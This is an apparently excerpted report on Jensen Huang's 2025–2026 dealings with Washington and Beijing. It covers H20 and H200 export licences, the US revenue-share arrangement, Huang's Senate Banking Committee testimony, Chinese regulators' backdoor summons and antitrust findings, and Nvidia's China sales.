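Huang met Trump again on 6 August. Two days later Reuters reported, citing a US official, that the Commerce Department had begun issuing H20 licences. On 10 August the Financial Times reported that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from the chips they were licensed to sell in China. That report also relied on unnamed sources, but Trump confirmed it the next day. He said he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had talked him down to 15. He also called the H20 obsolete.

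Nvidia's quarterly filing at the end of August confirms that the government granted licences that month for some customers in China. The president had demanded 15 percent of the revenue, but the filing reports only that officials expected to receive 15 percent or more and that the government had not published a regulation requiring it.

Washington's 15 percent share of H20 revenue may also have been unlawful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. Supporters could answer that a company may agree to pay voluntarily, but a payment the president demands in return for a licence is not very voluntary. Moolenaar warned that sharing the revenue would give the government a reason to approve sales that strengthen China's AI. The payment also does nothing to solve the security problem, since an H20 is just as useful to a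 Chinese laboratory whether or not Washington takes a share of the revenue.

### Huang before the Senate

Huang's July 2025 trip to Beijing drew bipartisan concern in Congress. Before the visit, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren wrote to him, urging him not to meet companies working with China's military or intelligence services, or those suspected of undermining US chip export controls. The Trump administration was more accommodating. Huang met Trump shortly before the trip, and Nvidia announced during it that the US government had assured the company it would grant licences to sell H20 chips in China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected to the decision.

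The espionage allegation is unproven. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called it groundless and a smear, according to Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026). In his written Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang denied giving the woman any sensitive or confidential information and said he had not believed she was a spy. Neither he nor Warren, in her opening statement at the same hearing, linked the allegation to his 2025 visits.

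A Justice Department official told Newsweek on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Attorney General Todd Blanche said the same under his own name three days later (ABC News, 2026, *Blanche*). Trump had gone further, saying the department's investigation had "exonerated" Huang. But unnamed sources told Reuters that there had been no formal investigation of Huang before his reinstatement (The Korea Times, 2026, *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement*). Blanche had relied on continuing investigations of two Nvidia customers. He also said new evidence could still lead to charges, and Nvidia has not finished its own inquiry (Ma, 2026, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated' but AG Blanche leaves open*).

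The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang on 3 December. The notice for the hearing, *Protecting America’s AI Advantage*, listed him as the only witness. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, promised "not a witch hunt" but a search for facts, according to Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

Warren was less patient, saying that Huang had "repeatedly lied to the American people" to justify his sales to China. *Warren Opening Statement at Jensen Huang Hearing* (YubaNet, 2026), a text from her office, lists the alleged lies, including his assurance about China's military. She said that while he was giving that assurance, Nvidia sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, some of them to "Chinese military companies". She did not name the companies. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies includes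 Tencent, which is known mostly for games and messaging, so a sale to a listed company does not by itself put chips in military hands. Huang's assurance was also largely a prediction about what a cautious military would do, so it may have been wrong, or even self-serving, without being a lie.

Warren's charge about smuggling is more serious because it concerns facts. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's AI chips, although the New York Times had described the smuggling trade the year before. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, that June. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the committee Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia's inspectors look at some of the boxes in its data centres. He now accepts that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia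 chips into China. "It was not a lie," he told Warren about his earlier statements, explaining that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. That explanation covers only one customer, but in May 2025 he had spoken about diversion in general. The newspaper reports Warren cites show that he could have known about the smuggling, but not that he did, so they do not prove he lied.

Warren also asked whether Nvidia had told the government the truth about military risks when it applied for export licences. Huang replied that the company had argued China's military was unlikely to depend on American technology. Nvidia had therefore made the same argument to licensing officials that Huang made on television before the July trip.

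Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked why Huang still wanted to sell some chips to China when he accepted that Beijing was a threat. He answered that American companies should be able to compete abroad with older generations of their technology, as long as the government permits it. Britt called this "totally unacceptable" and attributed his mistakes to arrogance. Huang had set a condition in his written statement that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, which partly meets her objection. That would still allow many sales, because Nvidia's best chip becomes an older one when the company releases a new generation.

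The statement also includes an admission Huang did not make in 2025, that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". Few in Congress seemed satisfied. House members had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours two days earlier, and the chair of the House China committee said he was not credible, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes*.

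Warren asked whether Huang's donations explained why the administration had allowed the sales, citing $1 million for Trump's inauguration and another $1 million to dine with him at Mar-a-Lago. She offered no evidence that they did. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, when senators could ask him under oath why the government reversed its position on the H20.

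## How Beijing received the visits and what happened to chip sales

Huang was very popular with the public in Beijing in July 2025, and most officials were just as friendly for about two weeks. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet and data regulator, summoned Nvidia over the security of the H20 chip. Nvidia then sold almost none of the H20s that Washington had agreed to license.

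### The welcome

In Beijing, Huang posed for selfies with fans and signed leather jackets, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026). Commerce Minister Wang Wentao said, with little exaggeration, that Huang had dominated social media. At the same press conference, Wang said that "decoupling", the separation of the US and Chinese economies, would not happen, according to DIGITIMES's *China's commerce minister meets Nvidia CEO, stresses that US-China decoupling is unfeasible* (2025). Huang's visit suited that message because he runs the world's most valuable company.

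The CCPIT, Huang's host, used the visit in the same way. On 16 July its WeChat account reposted a commentary from Niutanqin, a blog with links to state media, which Geopolitechs summarised in English. The blogger wrote that foreign companies were "voting with their feet" against decoupling, noted that 15 percent more US exhibitors had come than the year before, and suggested that Trump "should really learn from Jensen Huang". The organisers had reason to be pleased that Huang came, since Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, a star of earlier expos, stayed away from this one.

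The foreign ministry was more reserved when a reporter asked about the H20 on 15 July. Spokesperson Lin Jian declined to discuss individual companies and repeated China's opposition to the "weaponization" of technology and trade. He did not welcome the chip's return, and the readouts of Huang's meetings contain no promise to buy it.

### The arguments over buying the H20

Chinese technology companies mostly wanted the H20. Domestic chip makers had used the three months without it to develop alternatives, some with more memory and others with lower power use or better support for popular AI models. But most people in the industry still thought the H20 offered the best performance for the money when running trained models, according to Geopolitechs. It also ran the Nvidia software that many in the industry already used.

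Buyers worried mainly about supply. Most estimates of the H20s available for China were between 300,000 and 400,000, though some reached a million. At the end of July, Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more from its manufacturer, TSMC, because its stock could not meet Chinese demand, as Deutsche Welle noted in its Chinese-language coverage.

Some of the opposition was about American motives. Lutnick's and Bessent's remarks on why Washington was releasing the H20 had spread on Chinese social media and did not help Nvidia. One reader accused the United States of dumping cheap, low-end chips as soon as Chinese ones had caught up. Another wanted China to reject Nvidia and "go all-in on our own chips". The commenters had understood Lutnick's remark about addicted developers, but a newsletter's selection of angry comments cannot show how common their views were.

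A more practical objection was that the April licence rule had shown Washington could cut off supplies overnight, which made it risky to build a business on the H20. Every H20 sold was also an order that Huawei or Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, did not get. Chip designers need orders to pay for their next product and customers to find the bugs in their software. Geopolitechs expected the H20's return to hurt Chinese chip companies for a while without changing China's long-term move to its own chips.

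A company like Tencent gains by buying the best chip it can get today, but it shares the benefits of a strong domestic chip industry with the whole country, including its competitors. Left to themselves, the big internet companies would probably have bought a lot of H20s, so officials who wanted to prevent that had to step in.

### What the authorities did

Chinese agencies announced some of their steps. Others are known only from news reports that cite unnamed people.

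| Date | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2024 | Market regulator opens an antitrust investigation of Nvidia | Announced |
| 21 July 2025 | Ministry of State Security warns of backdoors in foreign chips | Announced |
| 31 July 2025 | Cyberspace Administration summons Nvidia over the H20 | Announced |
| July and August 2025 | Notices discourage companies from using the H20 | Reported |
| 15 September 2025 | Market regulator finds that Nvidia broke antitrust law | Announced |
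| September 2025 | Cyberspace Administration tells companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D | Reported |
| 2026 | Limits on imports of the H200 | Reported |

A backdoor is a hidden way to bypass a device's normal protections. The summons notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), gave two reasons for suspecting one in the H20: US lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The notice did not name any of the experts or describe a flaw in the H20.

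The translations differ in how sure the regulator sounds. In Geopolitechs' version, Nvidia's chips "have been exposed for having serious security issues". Xinhua, the official news agency, used more careful wording in its English report, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), where the chips "have been alleged to pose serious security risks". The CCPIT, which had hosted Huang two weeks earlier, put the Xinhua story on its website.

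Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill in May 2025 to require location checks on restricted AI chips, and in July the White House's AI Action Plan proposed exploring them. These plans gave Beijing reason to worry about the next chips it might buy, but they were weak evidence that the H20 could already report its position to Washington. If it could, there would have been less need for a new law.

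The notice also treated tracking and remote control as much the same problem. A simple location check can time how long a chip takes to respond to a server in a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is nearby. Such a check might show that a chip sold to Singapore was not there, but it would not let anyone read the chip's data or switch it off.

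Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave no one a way to access or control them remotely. It expanded on this in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Nvidia argues that any backdoor built for one government will eventually help hackers too. Nvidia also aimed the post at Washington, where some policymakers wanted kill switches in exported chips.

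In August, Huang said that China had asked about backdoors and that Nvidia had made it very clear there were none, according to 德正 (2025), writing for Deutsche Welle. A company would deny having a backdoor either way, and outsiders cannot easily check a chip with tens of billions of transistors. But Nvidia has a strong reason not to build one, because it sells to governments and companies all over the world and the discovery of a backdoor would be ruinous.

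*Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) makes the episode sound more personal than it was, since the official notice mentions only the company. Under Chinese law, a summons obliges a company to explain itself and fix any problems, but it is not a penalty. The maximum fine for ignoring security flaws is 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), which is negligible for Nvidia.

The greater danger for Nvidia was a formal cybersecurity review. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration opened one into Micron, an American memory chip maker, and Micron failed it within two months. Operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop buying Micron's products, and many private companies became nervous about them too. Buyers knew what had happened to Micron, although the regulator had not opened such a review of Nvidia when it issued the summons.

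The reported notices probably mattered more for sales. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) cites unnamed people who said that authorities had spent several weeks discouraging companies from using the H20, most firmly for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. Because this was advice rather than a published ban, officials could deny it, relax it or make exceptions. In September the Financial Times, also citing unnamed sources, reported that the Cyberspace Administration had gone further and told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, the newer chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

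China's commerce ministry also denied that Washington had released the H20 at China's request. Lutnick had described the chip as part of a deal on magnets, and the two accounts could both be true if the Americans offered the chip without being asked. The denial meant that Beijing did not have to treat the H20 as a concession it had won, and could discourage purchases without looking ungrateful.

China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia in December 2024, according to Global Times' *China's top market regulator launches probe into Nvidia* (2024). The investigation began a month before Huang's first visit of 2025 and concerned Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, which the regulator had approved in 2020 on several conditions. One condition required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, which became difficult once the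 US government restricted exports. On 15 September 2025, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken both antitrust law and the 2020 decision, and said it would investigate further, as Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025) reported.

The announcement came while US and Chinese officials were negotiating over tariffs in Madrid. Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025) reports that China had also opened an anti-dumping investigation the same weekend. Nvidia was a convenient way to pressure Washington, so the timing may have had little to do with Huang, the H20 or even Mellanox.

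### Sales before and after

Some of Nvidia's quarterly China sales figures cover only the H20, and others cover everything it sold to Chinese customers.

| Period | Sales | Main influence |
|---|---|---|
| Year to 26 January 2025 | $17.1 billion to China, all products (about $4.3 billion a quarter) | H20 needed no licence |
| Quarter to 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion of H20s | US licence rule began on 9 April |
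| Quarter to 27 July 2025 | No H20s to China; $2.8 billion billed to China, all products | No licences yet |
| Quarter to 26 October 2025 | About $50 million of H20s | Chinese guidance and local competition |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion of licensed chips, including the H200 | Limited US licences and Chinese import limits |

The April 2025 figure is high because Nvidia could sell freely for most of the quarter. Customers who expected restrictions may also have bought early. Nvidia could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s after the rule took effect.

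Fortune reported that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the July quarter, though it sold some to customers elsewhere. The $2.8 billion it billed to China, down from $3.7 billion a year earlier, came from products the April rule did not cover, such as gaming chips.

The October 2025 quarter was the real test of sales, because Washington had begun granting licences in August. At the end of that month, Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s if "geopolitical" issues eased. It sold about $50 million, at most 2.5 percent of the estimate. On NVIDIA's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the company blamed the lack of large orders on "geopolitical issues", a vague term that doesn't blame either government, and on growing competition in China. VectorShift's summary of the call also records this explanation.

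The table cannot show whether Huang's visits affected chip sales. Sales collapsed after the warmest visit, but three other things changed between July and October. The US government started issuing licences, but only to some customers, and it wanted a share of the revenue. Chinese officials told companies to avoid the chip, and Chinese chip makers were increasing production. Any one of these changes could have altered sales by billions of dollars, and there is no comparable case in which Huang did not visit.

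AMD is not a very useful comparison for Nvidia. It announced the same promise of licences for its China chip, the MI308, on the same day, but the two companies sell different chips with different software, and the Cyberspace Administration had summoned Nvidia, not AMD.

Some customers may have been waiting for a better chip. By August Reuters had reported that Nvidia was developing the B30A, a more powerful chip for China, and Huang confirmed that he was discussing a successor to the H20 with the US government. Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Those chips do not necessarily count as sales to China, so the table understates how much Chinese companies relied on Nvidia.

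### The H200 in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed chip purchases at their summit in South Korea in October 2025. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January the Commerce Department agreed to consider applications case by case.

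The H200 was a much bigger concession than the H20. Both belong to the same Hopper generation, but the H200 does more than six times as many calculations a second, so it is good for training models as well as running them. Washington also changed how it collected its share. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and those bound for China first had to enter the United States, where they were subject to a 25 percent import tariff. That presumably avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, which had made the earlier 15 percent arrangement legally doubtful.

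AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved 10 Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance. Beijing then held up the sales. The US granted the first limited permissions in February, according to the Korean site iNews24, but small deliveries did not begin until July.

Between those dates, in May 2026, Huang returned to Beijing as a late addition to Trump's state visit. He boarded the president's plane during a refuelling stop in Alaska and attended Xi's banquet. The deliveries followed two months later, but none of these reports links them to his presence.

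The Financial Times reported in August that Tencent and ByteDance had each received about 10,000 H200s. That is enough to be useful for training, since DeepSeek reported using 2,048 less powerful chips for its V3 model, but far too few to run AI services for hundreds of millions of users. Beijing may have wanted its best companies to have good chips for training, where Chinese alternatives were weakest, while reserving the larger market for domestic suppliers. This is only an inference from the quantities, as no published Chinese policy states it.

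Nvidia was cautious too. By late August it had shipped its first H200s to China but expected no data-centre revenue there in the coming quarter, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the three months to 25 October, about 2 percent of the $108 billion in total revenue it had forecast for the quarter. If all 10 approved buyers had taken 10,000 chips each, the average price would be $24,000, which is plausible for an H200.

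On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. At the same rough price, those chips would be worth more than $14 billion, about six times what Nvidia had just sold. The backlog makes Beijing's limits the most likely cause of the halt, though Washington was also becoming stricter.

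That same week the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips shipped to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, partly to stop Chinese companies from using chips in overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures. If Washington enforces the rules strictly, Chinese companies will lose much of the foreign computing power that had made Beijing's import limits easier to bear.

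### The state press after Huang's return

Huang resigned on 12 November amid the unproven espionage allegation, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. Journalists disagreed about how Beijing received his return. *Chinese state media celebrates Jensen Huang's Nvidia return* (Cole, 2026) quotes the China scholar Steve Tsang as saying that Beijing "could not have been happier". *China warns Nvidia’s Jensen Huang comeback doesn’t end ‘malicious’ risks from US* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, instead emphasises Beijing's warnings about continuing risks from the US.

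The Global Times, a nationalist newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, called the spying allegations a political witch hunt and reported that Nvidia staff had cheered Huang's return. But an editorial on 24 November warned readers not to expect looser chip restrictions and urged China to become more self-reliant in semiconductors. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University expected Huang's return to affect the timing and tone of Beijing's response more than its substance. He thought the important question was whether Washington would change the restrictions.

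By 2 December the newspaper was criticising Huang himself. Global Times' *Hawkish US lawmakers have gotten worked up, let them fuss* (2026) objects to his view, set out in a statement Nvidia prepared for his closed-door questioning in Congress, that America should get the best chips first. The editorial calls this a "zero-sum mindset" and says he and the lawmakers attacking him have much the same basic aims. It also says Chinese chips are progressing from "usable" to "good to use".

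The Global Times' advice to rely on Chinese chips matched what officials had reportedly been telling companies since the summer of 2025, although the paper does not make chip policy and is often more strident than the government.
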